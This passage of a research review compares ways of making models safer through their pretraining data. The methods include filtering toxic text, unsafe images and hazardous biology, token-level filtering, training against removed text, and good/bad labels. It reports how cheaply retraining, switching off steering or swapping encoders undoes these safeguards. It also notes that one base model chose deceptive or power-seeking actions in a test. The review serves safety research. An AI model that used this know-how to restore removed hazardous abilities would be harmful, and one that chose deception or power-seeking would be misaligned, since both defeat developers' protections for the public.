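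Li and colleagues also tried two methods that, unlike steering, change the model's weights. After supervised fine-tuning on general instructions and answers, the clean model scored 39.3 on *ToxiGen* and the 10% model scored 37.6, so the 10% model did better by only 1.7 points. After DPO, the scores were 38.9 and 27.5, and the 10% model did better by 11.4 points. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, the clean model scored 29.7 after DPO and the 10% model scored 13.0, with little difference in loss. The DPO results are the most practically relevant in the study because DPO is widely used.

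The evidence on attacks is weaker. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 46% of harmful requests to the clean model and 38.5% of those to the 10% model. With only 200 requests, that gap could easily be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models.

### What the 4chan experiment leaves uncertain

The proposed mechanism, a clearer internal concept of toxicity, does not explain all the results. Recognition of toxicity kept improving as the share of 4chan data rose to 25%, but steering worked best at 10% and less well above that. Li and colleagues tested only one model size and expect the best share to differ for other models.

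The 10% model was also trained on roughly two billion more tokens than the clean one. The check with equal numbers of tokens covered only MMLU, so it doesn't rule out that the extra data made the model easier to steer. 4chan also differs from C4 in style as well as toxicity, because its posts are short, informal exchanges. Adding the same amount of polite forum discussion to another model's training data would have separated the effect of toxicity from those of style and extra data.

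The clean model was trained on standard C4, which had been filtered with Google's word list but had little other filtering for toxicity. In the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, the word list reduced toxic output much less than the strictest Perspective filter did. Li and colleagues therefore compared lightly filtered data with deliberately contaminated data, so their results do not show how a model trained on strictly filtered data would respond to DPO.

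All the toxicity scores come from Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that it detects antisemitism only at a very basic level, which is a serious gap when the added data come from 4chan. Most *ToxiGen* statements contain no slur, so a model could score 2.6 by avoiding crude words while still continuing prompts with subtler prejudice. Human ratings of the steered text would help show whether this happened.

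Even if the scores are accurate, they show that toxicity was better suppressed, not that it was removed. Anyone with the weights could switch the steering off and have a model more toxic than one trained on clean data. DPO is harder to undo, but Li and colleagues did not measure how quickly toxicity returned after further training. More of it may return in the models trained on more 4chan data.

### Image generators trained on different shares of unsafe pictures

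Friedrich and colleagues ran a similar experiment on image generators. These generators have a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and an image model, which gradually turns random noise into a picture that fits those numbers. The researchers kept an existing text encoder, T5-Gemma, fixed and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter image model from scratch.

Image generators made the training pictures. A classifier called LlavaGuard marked 96,000 of the 7.94 million pictures (1.2%) as unsafe, in nine categories that included nudity, violence, weapons, hate and self-harm. The researchers then built seven datasets. They repeated unsafe pictures to raise the unsafe share to 5% and 9.6% at full size.

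Each finished model received 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, which were meant to produce unsafe pictures. LlavaGuard judged the results.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Number unsafe | Unsafe output, all prompts | Safe prompts only | Adversarial prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
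| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

Unsafe output rose with the unsafe share of the data, but most of the increase came early. Going from 0% to 1.2% added 4 points, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1. Friedrich and colleagues summarise this with a curve in which *p* is the unsafe share in per cent:

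unsafe output = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*¹·¹⁶ / (1.2¹·¹⁶ + *p*¹·¹⁶)

By this formula, 1.2% unsafe data produces half of the maximum effect, and output levels off at about 27%. The curve has four adjustable numbers and the experiment tested only four unsafe shares, so a good fit is expected. The curve describes the results, but there is little reason to trust its predictions for shares between or beyond those tested.

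A second training run reproduced the rates at 0%, 1.2% and 9.6% unsafe pictures to within 0.4 points. In a larger check with five training runs on each of two datasets, the average rate was 17.7% with no unsafe pictures and 21.8% with 1.2% unsafe pictures. Individual results for the fully filtered models ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, so 16.6% is only a rough estimate. The published results of this check have the same first row and first column for both datasets, which may be a copying error. Tripling the size of the model hardly changed the rates.

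### Proportion, number and type

Two of the datasets contained the same 96,000 unsafe pictures. Training on the one with 7.94 million pictures in total led to 20.6% unsafe output, and training on the one with 1 million led to 26.2%. Cutting the dataset from 7.94 million to 1 million pictures while keeping the unsafe share at 1.2% made no significant difference to the rate of unsafe output. The rate was higher with only 100,000 pictures, perhaps because so little data makes the whole model worse.

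The proportion of unsafe pictures matters partly because every model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 pictures at a time, so smaller datasets were repeated more often to reach the same total of 25.6 million viewings. With 1.2% unsafe pictures, a model was shown unsafe material about 310,000 times, regardless of how many different pictures that involved. With 9.6%, it was shown unsafe material about 2.5 million times.

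To separate the effect of the proportion of unsafe pictures from the effect of how many times a model is trained on them, the researchers trained another model on data with 0.6% unsafe pictures for twice as long. Its rate was almost unchanged, at 18.4% after 100,000 steps and 18.8% after 200,000. By then it had been trained on as much unsafe material as the 1.2% model had after 100,000 steps, when that model's rate on the same prompts was 20.0%. The difference is in the direction Friedrich and colleagues expected, but it is small and depends on a single run. Whether the proportion or the total amount matters more, a developer with a fixed training budget can judge a filter by the share of unsafe pictures left in the data.

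On safe prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe pictures, and the differences between models were not significant. Each rate is based on only 5 to 15 unsafe pictures, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The tests also don't measure stereotypes. A generator that draws every cleaner as a woman would pass all of them, and such pictures typically come from harmless prompts.

Some kinds of harm depended on the data much more than others. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4-point rise between 0% and 1.2%. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. Hate and self-harm showed no consistent trend. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that examples matter most where a model must learn what something looks like. Whether a scene is hateful depends more on context, which a model can build from ordinary elements.

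### What remains when the unsafe pictures are gone

The most surprising result is that a model trained only on pictures LlavaGuard classified as safe still produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time. One possible reason is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe pictures. Three other classifiers checked the training pictures, and at least two of the three flagged about 80,000 of them, or 1.0%. Friedrich and colleagues consider this far too few to explain the 16.6%. Their own results suggest it could explain part of that figure, since training data that was 1.2% unsafe raised unsafe output by 4 points. When they kept only pictures that all four classifiers had passed, unsafe output fell by 3 points, to 13.6%, so LlavaGuard's misses explain a modest share of the original rate at most.

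Classifier errors could account for more of the unsafe output. The four classifiers' estimates of the fully filtered model's unsafe output ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, although all four found that it rose when 1.2% of the training data was unsafe and rose again at 5%. LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% of the filtered model's pictures as unsafe a quarter of the way through training, compared with 15.6% at the end. Partly trained models draw more malformed bodies, which the classifier may mistake for injuries, and they are unlikely to have learned more about violence than finished models. Friedrich and colleagues noticed a similar effect when excessive fine-tuning filled one model's pictures with artefacts that LlavaGuard flagged.

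The floor also appeared with real photographs. When the model was trained on 1.49 million photographs that LlavaGuard had passed, its rate was 23.1%, higher than in any run on filtered machine-made pictures. The photographs also differed in subject and number, so this comparison doesn't show that realism itself raised the rate.

The text encoder also contributes. It was trained on other text, so it can represent a request for a bloody corpse even if the image model was never trained on a picture of one. Friedrich and colleagues retrained the image model with CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and captions, and with SafeCLIP, a version altered to weaken its representation of unsafe content.

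| Text encoder | No unsafe training pictures | 1.2% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Filtering the pictures lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points with each encoder, so the effects of the two measures add up. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) provides further evidence that the encoder affects unsafe output. It fine-tuned only the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an existing image generator, and unsafe output fell although the image model's weights had not changed. This only suppresses the image model's old behaviour, because anyone can recover it by putting the old encoder back.

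Friedrich and colleagues could not trace the encoder's contribution to a single direction. Unsafe output was 15.6% before they subtracted the direction that best separated unsafe from safe prompts and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error. They conclude that the image model assembles much of the unsafe content from safe parts. For example, a model that can draw a person, a knife and red paint has most of the parts of a violent scene. Chance also affects the outcome. When they ran 256 prompts 16 times each, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, 2% always did, and the rest sometimes did.

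This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The training procedure used other networks, such as DINOv2, to measure how closely the model's pictures matched the originals. Those networks had been trained on other data, and some of what they learned could have passed to the image model.

If removal means matching a model that never saw the unsafe images, the right target for an unlearning method is the floor of about 17% on this test, not zero. Even if a method erased everything the generator learned from those images, the generator could still fail adversarial prompts at that rate.

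### Leaving out whole classes of objects

Removing some kinds of content from training data can leave a model almost unable to produce them. In *Pristine Models*, Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet, a collection of about a million pictures in 1,000 classes. They treated 131 classes of dogs and similar animals as safe and the other 869, including garbage trucks, as stand-ins for forbidden content. When asked for a forbidden object, models trained on all the classes drew a recognisable one 56–67% of the time, compared with 0–2% for models trained only on the safe classes.

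The two studies differ in what they try to remove. A generator trained on pictures of dogs can't easily produce a convincing garbage truck, and a classifier counts only a garbage truck as a failure. Violence is a much broader category, and most of the elements that can make up a violent picture also appear in safe ones. We should therefore expect filtering to remove a particular face, logo or object more completely than a theme.

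They also reached different conclusions about image quality. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality. Their models' FID, which measures the distance between generated and real pictures (lower is better), stayed between 26.3 and 28.1 with no trend. Rajan and colleagues found that training only on safe classes worsened FID from 7.9 to 10.7 in one design and from 6.7 to 8.2 in another. The difference in scale is enough to explain the disagreement, since Rajan and colleagues discarded 87% of the classes and Friedrich and colleagues discarded 1.2% of the pictures.

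Rajan and colleagues propose a compromise in which a separate part of the network learns the forbidden classes and developers delete it after training. The remaining model generated almost no forbidden objects, and its FID recovered to 8.4 and 7.3. A relearning test could use both this model and the safe-only model as references, which would show how much the remaining part had learned about the forbidden classes.

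### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,100 attractive pictures, a common way to improve a generator's style. All four classifiers had rated the pictures safe, but unsafe output still rose in every model.

| Unsafe share of pretraining data (full-size datasets) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
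| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | +8.7 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | +6.0 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | +4.4 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | +5.8 |

The fully filtered model's safety declined the most, but it was still the safest. Its lead over the model with 9.6% unsafe data shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. The version with SafeCLIP rose by a similar amount, from 9.2% to 18.6%, so it kept its advantage over the version with T5-Gemma.

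Qi, Zeng and colleagues found a similar loss of safety when they fine-tuned chat models on harmless instructions, but the cause here must be different. The image models had received no safety training that fine-tuning could undo, and the filtered one had no unsafe training pictures to reproduce. Friedrich and colleagues think fine-tuning made the models more capable and realistic, so they produced more convincing images from unsafe prompts.

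This result suggests that relearning tests that rely on harmless data can be misleading. Among the full-size models, unsafe output increased most in the one that had never been trained on unsafe images. Without that control, researchers could have mistaken the 8.7-point rise for the return of hidden knowledge.

### Where the studies disagree

In both the language and image experiments, models pretrained on more harmful material produced more of it before any intervention, whether the material was web text, 4chan posts or pictures. All three main studies also found that models still produced a good deal of harmful output after their training data was filtered.

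Most of the apparent conflict between Li and colleagues, who recommend adding toxic data, and Friedrich and colleagues comes from measuring harm at different stages. Li and colleagues focus on the model after steering or DPO has suppressed its toxicity. Friedrich and colleagues measured models that had no safety training, and their fine-tuning aimed to make images more beautiful. No one has yet tested whether an image generator trained on some unsafe pictures would respond better to safety training than one trained on fully filtered data.

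The measurements also differ. A *ToxiGen* score of 16.3 rates the toxicity of text on a scale of 100, while 16.6% is the share of pictures that a classifier rejected, so the similarity between the two numbers is meaningless. Recognizing toxic content matters more for language models than for image generators, because people use language models to moderate comments and the models may need to detect when their own answers are becoming abusive. Filtering may therefore weaken an ability in language models that Friedrich and colleagues had no reason to measure.

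The results differ most sharply on ordinary fine-tuning, which both teams tried. Image models pretrained on less unsafe data still produced less unsafe output after fine-tuning. In the language models the order reversed, and the model pretrained with 10% 4chan data ended up slightly less toxic than the clean one. That reversal was only 1.7 points on *ToxiGen* and 2.2 on *RealToxicityPrompts*, with two training runs per dataset, so it may not replicate. The reversal after DPO was much larger and is harder to dismiss.

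The measure of success also depends on who controls the model. For a company that keeps its weights private and controls every stage of training, the DPO result is a reason to test keeping some toxic data instead of deleting as much as possible. Other experiments also cast doubt on extreme filtering, since keeping only the safest text can raise attack success. For an open-weight model, the toxicity of the base model matters more because users can undo later training, and both teams' results on that measure favour filtering. Atil and colleagues note that models represent toxicity differently from facts and spread it across many layers, so neither conclusion necessarily applies to hazardous knowledge.

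## Experiments that remove hazardous knowledge from training data

Filtering training data has a better record with hazardous knowledge than with toxic text or unsafe images. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained language models without most of the web's text on dangerous biology. The models scored no better than chance on one test of the subject, and they withstood far more retraining than models whose safeguards came from post-training. Later studies found that the missing knowledge can take little training to add, so the protection depends partly on who can get the data.

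### A blocklist and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues began with 24,453 scientific papers on the topics covered by the biology questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*. A language model extracted technical terms from most of these papers, then checked that each term was relevant. The researchers dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. They flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. A classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents could then estimate the probability that a flagged document was hazardous.

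The strong filter skips the classifier and deletes every suspect document. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main web text and 9.36% from the selected text used at the end of pretraining. The weak filter treats the web text the same way, but uses the classifier to decide which suspect documents in the selected text to keep, and removed only 4.96% of the documents there. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

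On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. More than a third of that set was hazardous, so the blocklist's precision must have been lower on ordinary web text, where hazardous documents are rarer. As a rough indication of how much lower, the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would have deleted only 0.94% of the web documents, about one in nine of those the blocklist flagged. Even the version that ran the classifier on all suspect documents increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%.

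### What the filtered models knew

The table gives scores on two versions of the WMDP biology test. One version shows the model all four options, while the other hides them and compares the probability the model gives each answer. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Options hidden | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong (blocklist only) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
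| Weak (classifier also checks selected text) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier also checks all text | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. When the options were shown, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of that remaining lead may reflect test-taking skill. O'Brien and colleagues had set aside the questions that other models could answer without reading the question, and the strongly filtered model scored 49% on those. Weaker clues of the same kind could remain in the other questions. The model could also have worked out some answers from ordinary biology.

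The differences between the filters are too small to support a ranking. The multiple-choice test has 868 questions, so chance alone can move a score by a point or two. The higher general averages in the last two rows come mostly from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

A filtered model might also score badly because the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 100,000 such questions, which they had screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap.

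### Retraining the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering training data with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Before any retraining, the two were about equally effective. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did so when the answer options were hidden.

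The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which cannot teach hazardous biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, so it had only suppressed the knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change, because filtering had kept them from learning much of it.

The researchers also retrained the models on the expert-chosen papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this retraining better than any of the others, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The test was demanding because the benchmark's questions came from the same collection as the papers. Scores rose less when the researchers instead used 80,000 of the most suspicious documents that filtering had removed.

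This second result shows more about how hard the subject is to teach than about whether filtering removed it, because a filtered model is close to being the control in a relearning test. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

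### Information in the prompt

Filtering training data cannot stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtered models that had also been trained with circuit breaking mostly failed to use it, but none of the defences held when a model was both retrained and given the abstract.

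How much this weakness matters depends on the user. Someone who has already found the right paper can read it without a model, so the model may add little. O'Brien and colleagues also think the weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, which could give trusted users a filtered model with a restricted library and give everyone else the model alone.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking made models more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to direct interference with their internal activity. On the other tests, the combination did about as well as filtering alone.

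The researchers also tried adding false information, but this failed. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers in two false versions, one subtle and one absurd, and mixed the results into the data for the end of pretraining. They expected false beliefs to make the true ones harder to learn. Retraining became slightly slower on multiple choice, but the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that biology-like text made the models better at using clues in the questions.

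### Anthropic's filtering study

In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues reported a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only accuracy above chance, which fell by 2.9 points from 8.7. The same calculation gives 42% for O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter on multiple choice. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss, and the results for mathematics were too noisy to interpret.

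The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to lose, since its score of 33.7% is well below what one would get on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. Chen and colleagues did not retrain their models either, so the study is better evidence that filtering is selective than that its effects last.

Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on machine-written test documents and found that a large Claude model following written instructions was the most accurate. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they added it as a second step after a smaller, fine-tuned classifier. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, but filtering with the small classifier alone worked. The researchers suggest that real web pages differed too much from the test documents. If so, a classifier's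 score on synthetic examples is a poor guide to its value as a filter.

### Filtering single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove only the unwanted passages from training documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a substitute for hazardous knowledge and biology as the related subject to preserve. For example, a page about football may contain one paragraph on treating a broken leg. A document filter has to delete the whole page or keep the paragraph, while token-level filtering aims to remove only the paragraph.

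Rathi and Radford changed the penalty that pretraining minimises to

loss = sum of *m*ₜ × (−log *p*ₜ)

where −log *p*ₜ is the usual penalty for token *t*, and *m*ₜ is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. The model then gets no training in predicting medical words. In the version called loss masking, it still reads them as context for the words that follow. In the version called removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it.

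To label the tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder for an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, and chose 600 directions related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended each label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count, not just the last word. Running this procedure on a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels.

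One paper compared document filtering with token filtering by training 521-million-parameter models on data with between 3% and 50% of tokens removed. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with either filter scored near chance on two medical exams. On common health questions, however, document filtering had a fairly mild effect, while token filtering made correct answers far rarer, by a factor that the paper gives as ten in one place and up to twenty in another.

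The effect also grew with the size of the model. Rathi and Radford express it as a slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For their largest model, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30 times, and token removal caused one of over 7,000 times. This means the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. The exact figure is uncertain because it apparently relies on extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest model they trained, which used roughly one 900th of the largest model's computation. The difference between the two filters is too large for this uncertainty to change which one caused the greater slowdown.

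When the researchers fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text, token removal was the hardest to undo. Models trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to reach the unfiltered model's loss as models treated with RMU, the unlearning method. Models trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many as the RMU models, and those trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, but they compared it with circuit breaking and measured answers to specific questions instead of the loss on medical text.

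### Why token filtering helped refusal training

Experiments with toxic data suggested that a model needs some exposure to harmful text to learn to handle it. If the same were true of knowledge, filtering it out of the training data would make a model harder to train to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford checked this by training their largest models to decline common health questions and answer ordinary requests, then testing them on new examples of both.

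The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned which subject to decline.

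Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to separate words it had been trained on from words it had not. A filtered model cannot identify toxic sentences this way, because they consist largely of words it has seen in harmless ones. Another of their tests supports their explanation. Probes on the filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, which are both unfamiliar to a model that has learned neither.

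This could also explain why document filtering failed. It leaves medical words scattered through the pages it keeps, so they are neither well learned nor clearly unfamiliar to the model. Rathi and Radford did not test this explanation directly. If a model refuses whatever is unfamiliar, a developer will also struggle to make it discuss one part of a filtered subject and decline another.

### Protein models and the price of retraining

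Protein language models learn to fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, much as text models predict words. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and their preferred safeguard has been filtering the pretraining data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) pretrained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses.

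The filter made the models worse at predicting viral sequences, by a margin that grew with model size, but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. On a second task, predicting the effects of mutations, the loss was statistically significant only in the two largest models. When the researchers left out only some groups of viruses, performance fell mostly on those groups, so the models had evidently learned little about them from the other groups.

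Retraining on the removed sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most $80 of computing. Larger models cost more to retrain, but the starting cost is very low. Maiwald and colleagues similarly estimated that one of O'Brien and colleagues' full retraining runs would cost about $50 for someone who already has suitable data. Most of the relevant protein data are public, but a good collection of truly hazardous text might not be.

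Teaching a model hazardous knowledge for the first time takes few resources, so the ease of adding it to a filtered model does not show that filtering only hid it. A filter can therefore remove the knowledge completely and still give little protection to an open-weight model.

The studies disagree about how model size affects the amount of retraining needed to recover the removed knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more retraining as a share of their pretraining tokens, while Rathi and Radford found the opposite. This may be because Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same number of tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford used more tokens for larger models, which makes any fixed amount of retraining a smaller share of the total.

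### Training against the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi designed DETER, which trains a model against filtered-out text, to raise the cost of retraining. They removed the most medical fifth of a corpus, measured in tokens, and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

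kept text: θ ← θ − η∇ℓ

removed text: θ ← θ + *c*η∇ℓ

where θ stands for the weights, ℓ for the prediction penalty, η for the size of an ordinary step and *c* for the strength of suppression. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that increases the penalty fastest. The first rule makes the kept text more probable, and the second makes the medical text less so.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

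| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage grows with model size, though Glarou and Jaggi changed the settings for the largest model and pretrained each model only once. At the largest size, the model's loss on general text was almost the same as without filtering, and its loss on biology questions rose only a little more than after document filtering. Suppression also worked without filtering in the smallest model, but combining the two gave a better trade-off.

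Even the largest of these quantities, 2.09 million tokens, is only 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model. The 0.10 million tokens that undid document filtering amount to about 75,000 words, which can contain only a small fraction of medical knowledge, so much of the recovery must come from learning the style and vocabulary of medical papers. This helps explain how a filtered model could recover after 100,000 tokens here but resist recovery for hundreds of millions in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, which measured knowledge of particular facts.

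Glarou and Jaggi's exam results point the same way. On medical questions, their two largest DETER models scored lower than the document-filtered ones throughout retraining, but by the end they scored no lower than the token-filtered ones. DETER's advantage over token filtering may therefore come more from delaying fluency than from delaying knowledge.

### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

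O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering worked for hazardous biology after disappointing results for toxicity. Scientific and technical facts are precise, so a model can learn them only from the small set of documents that contain them, while a propensity, such as using toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests, requires no precise information. On this view, the idea that a model needs bad data to behave well applies to propensities but not to knowledge.

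Suppose a single website gives the combination of the Varns' treasury as 4172. If a filter deletes that page, a model can't learn the combination from other text about Varns. But it can still pick up the idea of their supposed laziness from jokes, stories and remarks on many pages, including pages that no filter would flag.

The researchers found some direct evidence for the second half of the hypothesis by testing models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on data filtered to remove harmful content in general. These models were not consistently more resistant to retraining than models trained on unfiltered data, and prompts containing examples of harmful answers could still make them comply.

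Other results show that filtering does change propensities. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter more than halved the rate of toxic output on harmless prompts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a different propensity in models of the same size as O'Brien and colleagues', with an unfiltered model as the baseline. They removed most discussion of AI from the training data, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. They then asked the resulting base model to choose between two actions as an AI assistant, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people or seeking power. The filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. On a second set of questions, the rates were 22% and 40%. Filtering therefore reduced the propensity but did not eliminate it.

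Rarity also seems less important than the hypothesis implies. Medicine is a common topic, and Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their corpus to filter it out, yet Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored near chance on medical exams. Tice and colleagues removed 9.3% of their pretraining data, about the same share as O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter. Precision may be the deciding factor, because a model will lack a fact it cannot infer from other text if the filter finds every page containing that fact, whether there are ten pages or ten million.

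Harmful documents are easier to find in some subjects than in others. Hazardous biology has a specialised vocabulary, and a list of technical terms caught 98% of the relevant documents in O'Brien and colleagues' test. Toxic statements are harder to catch with a word list, since nearly all of those in *ToxiGen* contain no slur or swearword. Another possible explanation for why toxicity survives filtering is therefore that the filters miss more of it, in which case better classifiers would narrow the gap between toxicity and hazardous biology.

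Part of the apparent difference between knowledge and propensities may also come from the tests, some of which supply the kind of material that filtering removed. Many toxicity tests begin with a toxic prompt, which gives the model an example to continue. Filtering reduced toxicity much more when the prompts were harmless. The nearest equivalent for knowledge is a question with the relevant abstract attached, and filtered models did well on those questions.

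These results also may not hold for larger models. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only 18 points above chance on multiple-choice questions, so the filtered version had little ability to reconstruct missing facts from related science. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but warn that this trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that a filter misses.

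To separate these explanations, researchers would need to filter both a body of facts and a propensity from the same corpus with equal recall, then test matched models with and without examples in the prompt. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether precise facts stay missing as models get better at drawing inferences.

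## Experiments that rewrite, label or add training data

A model trained on filtered data has few examples of how to respond when a harmful subject comes up. Several research groups have therefore kept harmful material in pretraining but rewritten it to add context, marked it with a warning label or turned it into a refusal. Others have left the existing text alone and added documents that show the behaviour they want.

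In the imaginary web crawl, "lazy" follows "the Varns are" in 300 of 1,000 cases. A rewritten page might explain that neighbours used to say "the Varns are lazy" to justify taking their land. This keeps the phrase, so the count stays at 300, but the model learns to follow it with an explanation instead of another insult. With labelling, if a classifier marks 285 of the 300 sentences as bad and everything else as good, "lazy" follows in all 285 bad sentences and in 15 of the 715 good ones, or 2.1%. After the good label, the model gives "lazy" the same probability as a model trained on filtered text would, but it has also learned what follows the bad label. Adding neutral sentences is the least efficient remedy, because bringing the share down to 2% would take 14,000 of them.

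### Good and bad labels

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens each. A classifier called Detoxify scored every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. They call this conditional training, because the model learns how probable a sentence is given its marker. To generate text, they start the model with the good marker. For an ideal model and a sentence *x*,

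P(*x* | good) = P(*x*) × P(good | *x*) / P(good)

where P(*x*) is the sentence's ordinary probability and P(good | *x*) is the chance that the classifier marks it as good. If the classifier always marks a sentence as bad, its probability after the good marker is zero, however common it is on the web. If the classifier always misses it, the sentence becomes slightly more probable than before, because P(good) is below 1.

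Samples from an ordinary model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for the conditionally trained model, which was trained on labeled data. Filtering out toxic documents also worked well, but it made the model worse at predicting the last word of a passage. The conditionally trained model did slightly better on that test than the ordinary model.

Korbak and colleagues then tested whether they could add the labels later in training. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used labels only for the rest. Both models scored clearly worse on toxicity than the model that had labels throughout. In a parallel experiment on leaking personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the last half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth.

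Even a tenth of the training budget is far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning, so the comparison was more favourable to the models that started late than usual practice would be. But those models also had less labelled text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of starting early from the effect of more labels. Detoxify both labelled the training data and scored the results, the same circularity that Hartmann and colleagues criticised in work with Perspective API. Models trained with the labels also remained vulnerable to adversarial prompts. When another language model searched for prompts that drew out toxic text, the toxicity scores were still rising after ten rounds.

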